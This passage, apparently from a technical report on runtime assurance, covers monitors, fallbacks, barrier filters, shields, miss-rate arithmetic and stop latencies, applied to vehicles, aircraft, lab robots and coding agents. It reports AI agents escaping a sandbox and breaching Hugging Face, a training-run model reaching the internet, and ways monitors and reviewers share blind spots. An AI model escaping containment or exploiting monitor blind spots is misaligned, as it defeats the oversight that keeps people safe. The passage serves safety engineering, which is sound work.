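$$S(v) = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. The recoverable set consists of the states in which the gap is at least $S(v)$. The monitor must switch earlier than this, because a policy that keeps control until the next check may spend the whole interval accelerating. In that time the vehicle covers $vT + bT^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v + bT$. The monitor should therefore leave the policy in control only if the gap exceeds

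$$D = vT + \frac{bT^2}{2} + (v+bT)L + \frac{(v+bT)^2}{2a}$$

With $v$ = 10 m/s, $T$ = 0.1 s, $b$ = 2 m/s², $L$ = 0.5 s and $a$ = 5 m/s², the parts are:

| What happens | Distance |
|---|---|
| The policy accelerates until the next check | 1.01 m |
| The vehicle rolls on at 10.2 m/s before the brake acts | 5.10 m |
| The brake stops the vehicle from 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m |
| Total | 16.51 m |

These numbers illustrate the induction. If the gap is 16.51 metres and the policy takes the worst possible action, then at the next check the gap is 15.50 metres and the speed is 10.2 m/s, and the vehicle needs exactly 15.50 metres to stop. If the gap is slightly smaller than 16.51 metres, the fallback takes over at 10 m/s and needs only 15 metres to stop.

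The warehouse vehicle's threshold of 1.9 metres was based on continuous monitoring. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle could travel another 0.2 metres past the threshold before the monitor detected it. The motor controller limits the vehicle to 2 m/s, so acceleration cannot increase this distance. The threshold should therefore be 2.1 metres.

The formula also relies on assumptions unrelated to the neural network, and errors in them can make the switching distance too short. If a wet surface halves the yard vehicle's braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs about 26.9 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 16.5 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 7.2 m/s. If the motor keeps accelerating the vehicle until the brake acts, the stopping distance rises to 18.9 metres even on a dry surface. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s adds about 4 metres over the 2.6 seconds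 it takes to stop.

### Changing the action instead of replacing it

Simplex intervenes abruptly, switching the yard vehicle from whatever the policy commanded to full braking. If the switch returns control as soon as the state looks safe, the two controllers may also alternate rapidly, which can wear out the actuators. One solution is to latch the fallback, so that it keeps control until some release condition holds. The construction forklift does this by waiting for an operator after it stops.

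A control barrier function filter avoids the abrupt switch by adjusting the policy's action as little as possible. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. Given the policy's action $u_{\text{policy}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the system stays in the set.

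For the yard vehicle, ignoring brake lag and the interval between checks, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, where $d$ is the gap. This is the distance to spare after a full stop. With $\alpha(h) = h$ per second, the condition reduces to a limit on acceleration:

$$u \le \frac{a h}{v} - a$$

At 10 m/s the limit works out as follows:

| Gap | Distance to spare | Greatest acceleration allowed |
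|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s², more than the motor can deliver |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0, so the vehicle may coast |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s², half braking |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

Under the same simplifications, Simplex would do nothing until the gap fell to 10 metres and would then brake fully. The filter makes the smallest change its condition permits at each moment, but it starts sooner. For this reason, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches in a simulated comparison by Hobbs and colleagues. A steeper $\alpha$ delays the intervention and makes it sharper.

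For the filter to work, every state in the set must have an available action that satisfies the condition. Full braking does so here. The action must also affect $\dot h$ directly. If $h$ were the gap alone, its rate of change would be $-v$ regardless of the acceleration at that instant, so the filter could not change it by adjusting the acceleration.

The Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own programs on a group of small robots over the internet, uses filters of this type to prevent collisions. Its operators cannot verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and filter its commands.

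The method doesn't transfer well to the coding agent. A slightly lower acceleration is a sensible compromise between two accelerations, but an unsafe shell command has no closest safe version. Changing one character in a folder name can change which data a command deletes. The agent's gate can approve or refuse a command, but there is rarely a useful action in between.

### Shielding a policy while it learns

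Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because the policy tries actions that nobody has vetted. Developers can penalise dangerous behaviour in the reward. Imrie and colleagues did this for a simulated delivery vehicle, but it still collided on some missions. Hobbs and colleagues note that such penalties are hard to weight correctly and do not guarantee safe behaviour in operation.

The alternative is a shield, a runtime assurance mechanism that blocks or replaces unsafe actions during training. If the vehicle has a limited number of positions and speeds, engineers can construct a shield by working backwards from collisions. They first remove every state in which the vehicle has collided. They then remove any state where every available action might lead to a removed state, and repeat this step until there are no more to remove. The remaining states are recoverable, and the shield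 permits only actions that keep the vehicle in them.

A policy trained behind a shield may never encounter the consequences of its worst actions. It could propose them as often after training as before, so removing the shield at deployment would be reckless. Hobbs and colleagues call it an open research question how best to include such mechanisms in training.

### Checking the fallback during operation

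Ordinary Simplex requires someone to verify the fallback beforehand. This is feasible when the fallback is to brake to a standstill, but much harder when a group of aircraft must avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each emergency plan at runtime.

At every step, the policy proposes a command. A second unverified controller then proposes a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends somewhere safe. For the yard vehicle, this might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stationary, then stay there". A decision module simulates the sequence. If the system would remain safe indefinitely, the module stores the sequence and executes its first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues the last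 sequence that passed.

The safety proof follows the same pattern as before. The module starts with a safe sequence and only replaces it with another safe one, so it always has one to follow. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong, but the module and the model it uses for simulation must be correct. When disturbances such as wind matter, the module has to consider every outcome they could produce, which takes more computation.

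A module that rejects every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a transparency theorem, which gives conditions under which the policy keeps control at every step. Each of the policy's commands must leave some safe sequence available, the second controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe sequence. Real components will seldom meet all three conditions, so the theorem is mostly useful for identifying where unnecessary interventions come from.

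In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks flew across a circle, and two collided. With run-time checks added, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

The four methods differ mainly in what engineers must establish in advance:

| Method | What engineers need beforehand | What happens when the policy proposes an unsafe action |
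|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Verified fallback and its recoverable set | The fallback takes over |
| Barrier filter | A function that marks the recoverable set, and a model of how actions change it | The filter makes the smallest sufficient change |
| Shield | A model of states and actions, usually simplified | The shield blocks or replaces the action, including during training |
| Black-box Simplex | A model of the system and one safe starting plan | The system follows the last plan that passed |

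### What the aviation standard asks for

ASTM International published the first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017 and a second version, F3269-21, in 2021. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the approach concentrates verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, so an aircraft can use a complex function that could not meet the usual requirements. Simple logic and pre-planned manoeuvres keep the verification manageable. The second version also allows filters.

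The standard's architecture permits several fallbacks on one aircraft, for example one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace, but these can conflict. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same moment, a simple design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may let the aircraft cross the boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate proofs for each fallback do not show that the aircraft is safe when fallbacks conflict, because each proof assumes that its fallback gets control whenever it is triggered.

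Engineers also need grounds for trusting the monitor and the switch. Adding another monitor would raise the same question about that monitor. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automated analysis, is more practical for these components than for a neural network because they are small. Engineers can state each component's assumptions and guarantees. In the yard, the scanner is guaranteed to report obstacles within a certain time, and the monitor's guarantee of a timely brake command depends on this. The combined proof holds as long as every assumption is met by a guarantee or a fact about the world.

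Runtime assurance also adds cost, complexity and components that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, is a Simplex design with a human pilot as the unverified controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. If that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

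In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor called over the radio for the third time, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

This is good evidence that the architecture can work outside a laboratory. The policy had failed completely, and the fallback worked without any input from it. But one rescue is not enough to estimate a success rate, and pilots rarely approach the ground too fast. A learned policy might reach the edge of its recoverable set many times a day, which would give small errors in the monitor far more chances to cause an accident.

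The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. These exceptions are reasonable, but the Simplex proof does not protect the pilot in those situations.

The ranking helped pilots accept the system. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery that would clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

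### Evidence from laboratory robots

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written safety rules into monitors for learned policies that control laboratory robots. The work was done entirely in simulation. A language model converts each rule, such as one against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, into a record of the substances, the actions to which the rule applies, the forbidden condition and the required response. A compiler then turns the record into a monitor. While the robot works, the monitors check each proposed action against the contents and temperature of every container, and they pass, modify or block it without using a language model.

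LabGuard's main result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from systems with monitors. The first system used monitors that an untuned language model had derived from the rules, and the second used those from the full LabGuard method. The result therefore shows the benefit of translating rules more accurately, rather than of adding monitors. LabGuard's own safety layer logged the unsafe events, so neither figure would include dangers that its monitors could not recognise.

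Yang and colleagues compared task success with and without the safety layer. Success was higher with the layer on all 14 tasks, by between 0.6 and 13.4 percentage points, although the layer changed fewer than 0.5% of control steps. The largest gain was on heating a liquid, from 33.3% to 46.7%. Results on that task varied by about ten points across three sets of trials with different random seeds, so the gain may be partly chance. Still, the monitors evidently did not stop the robots from working. The layer logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per attempt on these tasks, but there is no comparable count for the unprotected policy.

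Yang and colleagues made that comparison in a separate pouring test, using a weak policy that they provoked into unsafe behaviour. With the full safety layer, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, collisions fell from 1.9 to 0.5, and success rose from 10% to 40%. They scored the recorded movements afterwards and describe the scoring as independent of the safety layer, but they say in their appendix that it used the same compiled-monitor checker. The scoring was separate from the live run but used the monitors' definition of a violation.

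In a replay of 70 unsafe scenarios, monitors built from correct, human-checked records caught 54, and monitors built from LabGuard's automatic translations caught 41. The 16 scenarios that the human-checked monitors missed involved dangers for which nobody had written a type of monitor, such as reactions that generate heat.

LabGuard does not provide the guarantee central to Simplex, that the robot still has a safe action available when the monitor blocks one. Yang and colleagues say that their action filter lacks the guarantees of a full barrier filter, and the remaining 0.6 violations per attempt are consistent with that. The experiment supports the claim that monitors can reduce unsafe behaviour by learned policies, but not the stronger claim that they can prevent it.

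### Should engineers trust the guard more than the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible and rely on guards, their word for monitors that can intervene. They reason that critical systems need more confidence than testing alone can provide. In established practice, the rest comes from a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts work. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so the safety claim should rest on components that people do understand.

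An unverified policy is easier to make safe with a monitor and a fallback in some systems than in others. A conventional navigation system can detect whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back. A monitor for a self-driving car needs the locations of other road users, which usually come from machine learning. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on the same perception data will not block the car's path towards her.

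Perception can fail even when the sensors detect something. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian it had first detected 5.6 seconds before impact. The car classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a flawless check on the car's planned actions would have received the same faulty information.

Their preferred solution is layered, like the protection of a nuclear power station. The main AI system drives. A second AI system looks for danger and intervenes early and gently. A conventional emergency brake with simple sensors backs up both. The safety claim depends only on the brake, and the second system is there so that the brake is seldom needed.

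This seems the right default, since engineers can inspect the brake's logic but not the network's. But the quality of the policy still matters. Suppose a fallback fails once in 10,000 demands. A policy that triggers it 100 times a day will lead to a failure about every 100 days, while one that triggers it once a month will take more than 800 years on average. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace that confidence.

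### The cost of intervening too often

A guard designed for the worst case will often overestimate the danger. The yard vehicle's monitor is designed as if the policy were always about to accelerate as hard as possible, which it almost never is. If the designers also assume a wet surface, the vehicle brakes for anything within 27 metres and may be useless in a busy yard. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise the objection that simple guards may react late, give false alarms and have no response except braking hard.

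False alarms can also make a system less safe. The fighter pilot's remark about switching the system off also applies to a warehouse manager whose vehicles keep stopping for empty boxes. A sudden stop can throw a load off the vehicle or cause a rear-end collision.

The layered design addresses part of this objection. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake cannot tell a box from a boulder, so it would stop the car. The second AI system could avoid this stop by changing lanes earlier. They also suggest having several simple guards, each suited to a narrow situation such as slow traffic or an open highway, with a detector that selects the right one. The detector needs assurance too, because choosing the wrong guard could remove the protection.

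Designers can also reduce unnecessary stops without any AI. In the yard, the vehicle travels 5.1 metres before its brake acts, which is nearly a third of the switching distance. Halving the brake's delay would shorten the switching distance by 2.55 metres without reducing safety. Lowering the speed to 5 m/s would reduce the switching distance to about 5.8 metres. How many interventions are tolerable depends on the task, and engineers have to measure that in trials because the proof doesn't cover it.

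### Tasks with no safe fallback

The objection about missing fallbacks is more fundamental, because without a fallback there is no recoverable set and the induction cannot start. A forklift can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of its neighbour. But a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation leaves the patient in danger, and a laboratory robot that freezes while pouring may spill the liquid.

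Even stopping a car can cause harm that a collision monitor does not detect. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by the city of San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A taxi stopped in front of a fire engine can block it without violating the constraint "do not hit anything".

Sometimes designers can change the task so that a fallback exists. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it needs no sophisticated perception to stop safely. The coding agent already benefits from a similar change, because it works on a disposable copy that its supervising software can discard at any moment, leaving the company's data unchanged. A Simplex monitor should predict the full effect of every script, which the gate could never do. The sandbox compensates by keeping the session recoverable whatever the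 script does, provided that nothing escapes the sandbox.

If the agent instead changed a live database, ending the session halfway could leave some records updated and others not. With a database transaction, which applies a group of changes together or not at all, ending the session would work as a fallback until the changes take effect. After that, other programs may have acted on the new records. Nobody can reliably recall an email to a customer once it is sent, so all the protection for actions like this has to come beforehand, from a gate that can refuse the action, a person who must approve it, or credentials that do not allow it.

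## How much protection does an imperfect monitor give?

Real monitors sometimes fail to detect a person in the aisle. The Simplex proof does not account for such failures, so engineers have to estimate how many accidents the monitors will not prevent.

Suppose a policy takes $\lambda$ hazardous actions per hour and the monitor misses a fraction $m$ of them. Over $H$ hours that makes $\lambda H$ hazardous actions and $m\lambda H$ accidents, so

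$$\text{accidents per hour} = \lambda \times m, \qquad m = P(\text{miss} \mid \text{hazardous action})$$

An intervention that comes too late counts as a miss, so $m$ is one minus the monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous actions it catches in time. The formula slightly overestimates the risk because some missed hazards don't lead to an accident, but it also slightly underestimates it by leaving out accidents that the monitor itself causes, for instance by braking hard in front of another truck.

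A monitor's coverage depends on which controller it is monitoring. For this reason, *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes as "illusory" the solution of estimating how often the controller creates hazards, measuring the monitor's coverage separately in simulation, and multiplying to get the accident rate. The method is appealing because each factor is much easier to measure than the accident rate itself.

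### Why the average miss rate misleads

Suppose the warehouse vehicle had a cheaper monitor that used a camera instead of the laser scanner. The steering network takes one hazardous action in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ an hour. The developers test the monitor by staging 10,000 hazards, and it misses 100, or 1%. Multiplying the two figures gives 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour, or one in a million hours.

However, 150 of the staged hazards took place in glare from a low sun, and the monitor missed 90 of those, or 60%. It missed only 10 of the other 9,850, about 0.1%. The steering network relies on a camera too, and half of its hazardous actions occur in glare. The accident rate is therefore

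$$10^{-4} \times (0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.001) \approx 3 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is one accident in about 33,000 hours, a rate thirty times the first estimate. Both measurements were accurate, but the 1% was an average over hazards that seldom involved glare, and the network's own hazards often involve it.

The same calculation works for any list of conditions. If condition $c$ takes up a share $w_c$ of operating time, the policy takes hazardous actions in it at rate $\lambda_c$, and the monitor misses a fraction $m_c$ of those, then

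$$\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_c\,m_c = \bar\lambda\,\bar m + \operatorname{Cov}(\lambda_c, m_c)$$

where the bars denote averages over operating time. Multiplying the averages gives the first term and drops the second. If glare takes up 1.5% of the vehicle's hours, as it did of the tests, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The covariance would be zero if the network erred equally often in all conditions, and negative if it erred less in glare. A positive value seems more likely here, since a scene that is hard for one camera-based component tends to be hard for another.

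Terrosi and colleagues avoided the problem in a simulated car by measuring coverage on the controller's own crashes. They recorded the controller driving without the monitor, then replayed the trips that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds. Coverage was the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented. They could not leave the monitor on for the whole trip, because an early false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard. They acknowledge that the replay therefore leaves out any crashes that false alarms would cause.

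This kind of measurement gets harder as the policy gets better. At 10⁻⁴ hazardous actions an hour, 100,000 hours of driving yield about ten, too few to tell a 1% miss rate from a 10% one. Developers can simulate more driving, but then they have to show that the simulator contains the right amount of glare and that the network errs as often in simulation as it would in the warehouse. They also have to repeat the measurement after retraining, which can change the mix of hazards.

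### When several protections fail together

Glare is a common-cause failure in this example because it weakens both the policy and the monitor that should catch the policy's mistakes. A second monitor helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. The following figures use the same hazard rate and assume that, within each lighting condition, the laser scanner's misses are independent of the camera's.

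| Change to the vehicle | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Camera monitor never misses outside glare | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second camera monitor, which misses the same hazards in glare | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second monitor with a laser scanner, which misses 1% in any light | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Blinds that keep the glare out | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Terrosi and colleagues gave their monitor a laser sensor that the controller did not use. They rightly describe separate sensors as good practice, but separate sensors don't guarantee that the monitor and controller will fail independently. A camera and a laser scanner can both miss a clean glass panel because light passes through it. The blinds do better than any extra monitor in the table because they remove the condition for both the network and the monitor.

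Components can also share a weakness without sharing any hardware. Two neural networks of different designs may both fail to detect a crouching person if they were trained on the same images and nobody in those images was crouching. If a coding agent and its reviewer are copies of one language model, a misleading comment in a file that leads the agent to treat a deletion as harmless could have the same effect on the reviewer.

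OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents includes a check for problems that the first layer misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes that layer as a set of activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect suspicious patterns inside the model as it runs. A second model reviews what the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they let through. If the reviewer found three problems in that 5%, the probes would have missed about sixty. But this estimate covers only problems that the reviewer can recognise. If the probes and the reviewer had the same blind spot, the sample would turn up nothing and the probes would appear to miss nothing.

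The most sensitive work, which comprises training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal use of its coding agent, Codex, bypasses the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The 5% sample therefore gives no estimate of what the reviewer misses in this work.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers can multiply two separate probabilities if one of a system's two channels may be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed systems in which either channel can bring the system to a safe state. One channel is complex and certainly has faults, while the other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none.

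Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that its design contains a fault that could ever make it fail in service. Littlewood and Rushby showed that

$$P(\text{system fails on a random demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

They assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system then fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect was settled during design and does not vary with the light or the route. Learning that the complex channel has just failed therefore gives no information about whether the simple one has a fault. In the glare example, by contrast, the network's errors and the monitor's misses both depend on the light at that moment.

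Suppose engineers put a 1% probability on a design fault in the warehouse vehicle's original laser monitor, and each hour of driving counts as one demand. With a hazard rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, the bound on the accident rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour. This matches the faulty estimate for the camera monitor but means something different. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 5,000 hours a year would have at most five accidents a year on average. That average combines a 99% chance of no accidents with a 1% chance of up to 500 a year, because every vehicle has the same monitor and so would share any design fault. An insurer with many unrelated customers might accept that risk more readily than the warehouse's owner.

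This result doesn't help with the camera monitor, because we know it misses hazards in glare, which makes $p_B$ 1. For the laser monitor, the result covers only the design. Scanners also break, and engineers have to count those hardware failures separately. The 1% is a judgement based on proofs and reviews, because no feasible number of tests can establish that a design will never fail.

Littlewood and Rushby also deal with engineers who are unsure of both numbers. Their doubts may be linked. For example, the teams behind both channels may have worked from a list of hazards that left out trailers. Littlewood and Rushby reserve a probability $C$ for shared mistakes of this kind and assume that both channels then fail, which gives a bound of

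$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

If $C$ is only one in 100,000, the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Further work on the monitor's code would then help very little compared with rechecking the hazard list.

### When safe and unsafe situations look alike

Even a well-designed monitor can miss hazards if its sensors provide too little information. Suppose plastic strips hang across a warehouse doorway. The scanner detects the strips but gives only a faint indication of whether a person is standing behind them. Driving through at full speed is acceptable only if nobody is there.

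*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, proves a limit on any gate in this position. The limit relates three quantities:

- $\alpha$, the false-admission risk: the probability that the gate lets the vehicle through when somebody is there.
- $\beta$, the refusal rate: the probability that it stops the vehicle when nobody is there.
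- $\delta$, the distinguishability: the most that the probability of any sensor-based result can differ between the two situations. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern in both and 1 if they always reveal which is which.

The theorem is

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2 and the designers require $\alpha$ to be at most 0.01. The gate then lets the vehicle through at most 1% of the time when somebody is there. Because the gate decides from sensor readings, this probability can be at most 20 percentage points higher when nobody is there, which makes it at most 21%. The vehicle therefore stops at 79% or more of clear doorways.

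This argument applies however the gate works, so a better algorithm cannot overcome the limit. At the limit, designers can only trade missed hazards against unnecessary stops. A gate that let the vehicle through 90% of clear doorways would also let it through at least 70% of occupied ones. Likewise, the camera monitor that misses 60% of hazards in glare may be doing as well as its camera permits without making the vehicle stop almost every time there is glare.

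More readings may help, but slowly. For readings with independent Gaussian noise, the preprint derives an upper limit on $\delta$ that grows with the square root of the number of readings. If the person shifts each reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 16 readings give a $\delta$ of at most 0.2, and 64 give at most 0.4. If the person doesn't shift the readings, taking more of them doesn't help.

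The proof is only a few lines long and readers can check it, so the lack of peer review matters less than it would for an experiment. However, $\alpha$ is not the overall risk of a collision, because it applies only when somebody is behind the strips, and the theorem does not cover how often that happens. If it happens once in 10,000 passages, a gate that never stops the vehicle has an $\alpha$ of 1 but hits someone on at most one passage in 10,000. That rate would be far too high for people in a warehouse, but someone might reasonably accept it if the only harm were a scratched pallet.

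If designers will not accept such a risk, the preprint gives them three ways to work within the limit. One is to rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by locking the area behind the doorway while vehicles are running. The coding agent's equivalent problem is a folder that the gate cannot identify as local or shared, which designers can rule out by never connecting shared drives to the sandbox.

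They can also permit only actions that are safe in both situations. At 0.2 m/s, the vehicle travels about 5 centimetres while reacting and braking, so it could creep through the strips with a soft, touch-sensitive front bumper deeper than that. The coding agent could move the folder somewhere people can recover it, which does little harm even if the folder turns out to be shared. The remaining option is to hand over to the fallback.

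A sensor on the far side of the doorway would change the problem itself by raising $\delta$. This is often the best remedy if the designers control the building.

### Making the policy supply the evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson et al., 2021) proposed a way to keep the monitor simple without having it stop for every harmless object. The complex controller must supply a certificate, which is evidence that its proposed action is safe. A small checker examines the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate.

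The method relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find, as with a completed sudoku. In one of Jackson and colleagues' examples, the controller selects laser readings that show the road ahead is clear, and the checker confirms that they cover the lane densely enough.

In the warehouse, a beam that returns from beyond 2.1 metres shows that nothing blocked it within that distance. If neighbouring beams are never more than 5 centimetres apart over that distance, nothing wider than 5 centimetres can stand between them. The checker needs only geometry to confirm this. In dusty air, a simple distance monitor might brake for every speck. With certified control, the steering network could omit readings that it classifies as dust, provided that enough beams remain to cover the path. If it misclassifies a person as dust and omits those readings, the gap in coverage is wider than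 5 centimetres and the checker rejects the action.

The checker must verify that the readings are recent and came from the scanner. Otherwise the network could submit a certificate for an aisle that was clear a minute ago. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* also warns against skipping the check when the policy reports high confidence, since a policy that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

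For the coding agent, a certificate for deleting files could list each file's full path, and the checker could use the operating system to check whether they all lie inside the disposable copy. An explanation of why the deletion is harmless would not count, because a false explanation can be as convincing as a true one. If the agent writes a small function with a formal specification, it could supply a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, which a small program can check. But no comparable certificate exists for "the edits do what the task asked and nothing else", because nobody has stated that requirement formally.

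Certified control lets a simple checker use more of the information that the sensors gather, but the limit from the previous section still applies because a certificate can contain only what the sensors detected. For example, no selection of laser readings can show that the space behind the plastic strips is empty.

### Catching the hazard in time

A monitor that recognises a hazard still has to stop it before the harm happens:

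$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

On the warehouse vehicle, the first two terms take a fraction of a second because no person is involved in the decision. Monitors for software agents often run alongside the agent and alert a human, so each term can take much longer. OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, and late that year the company published self-reported figures for several of these delays in its own systems.

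In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, this caused confusion about whether the run ought to stop, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection took roughly a tenth of the total time, so a faster detector would hardly have helped.

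Some alerts before the July break-in also came early enough to act on. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If nobody acts on an alert, the accident formula counts the hazard as a miss, however good the detector was.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop the company's models, using a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs the models must get permission from this system before it generates anything, and it generates nothing if someone has stopped the job, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code. Output also stops, as it should, if Control Room itself fails.

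The 35 seconds cover only the last term of the inequality. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the clock starts when Control Room receives the instruction, and that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor the number of interventions that followed false alerts. A monitoring system can send the instruction itself, which would remove the human delay when OpenAI trusts it to do so. CIOL also notes that the underlying process may keep running after the model's output stops. A script the model has already started might therefore continue to do damage.

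OpenAI's goals and rules for the other stages allow much more time. NDTV Profit reports that the company is moving towards checking its most sensitive runs at least every 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that the company aims to alert people within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. SecurityWeek reports that responders then have 30 minutes to prove that a high-priority alert is false, or they must pause the activity.

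| Stage | OpenAI's figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's recent activity | At least every 30 minutes | Goal, October 2026 |
| Alert people once a concern surfaces | Within 30 minutes | Aim, August 2026 |
| Prove the alert false or pause the activity | Within 30 minutes | Rule, August 2026 |
| Stop the model's output | Within 35 seconds of the instruction | Company's claim, November 2026 |

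If these stages run one after another and each takes its full time, the model stops after about an hour and a half. The rule on false alerts is sensible because it makes pausing the default when people are unsure. But the rule already existed in September, and if the September alert counted as high priority, the rule called for a pause about two hours before the run stopped.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July with its expanded monitoring on. Business Today reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even a delay of an hour and a half in responding would have left time to intervene before the breach.

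The replay shows that the new monitors can detect a known incident, but gives little indication of what share of unfamiliar ones they would catch. OpenAI expanded the system after this incident, so its staff knew what the monitors needed to find. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the company did the reconstruction itself, without published independent validation, and that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the original evaluations. The September alert is better evidence of coverage because it came from a live run that nobody had staged, but it is a single case, and nobody can count the incidents that produced no alert.

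Delays lower coverage even when detection is perfect. Suppose one hazardous session in five does its damage within 90 minutes. A system that takes 90 minutes to stop the model then has a coverage of at most 80%. Until the model is stopped, only the sandbox limits the damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives sandbox containment as its approach during research.

Deleting a folder takes less than a second, so an alert that relies on a person to respond comes too late to prevent it. Commands like this need a gate that blocks them until a reviewer approves them, but this slows the agent down. If a reviewer model takes two seconds per command, an agent that issues 500 commands spends almost 17 minutes waiting. If designers can tell in advance which commands have fast or permanent effects, they can gate only those and leave the rest to a monitor that runs alongside the agent.

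## Does the safety argument survive a new policy, or one that can retry?

Developers change learned policies often. A company might retrain its warehouse vehicle's steering network every month and replace the model behind its coding agent whenever a better one comes out, but nobody can repeat a full safety assessment at that pace. Runtime assurance might make repeating it unnecessary, because the Simplex proof treats the policy only as a source of proposals. Engineers could base the safety argument on the gate and the fallback, then reuse it when they swap the policy. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, the unreviewed preprint by Wan and colleagues that also contains the limit on ambiguous doorways, finds that this works under conditions that one widely used kind of gate violates.

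### How retries get past a gate

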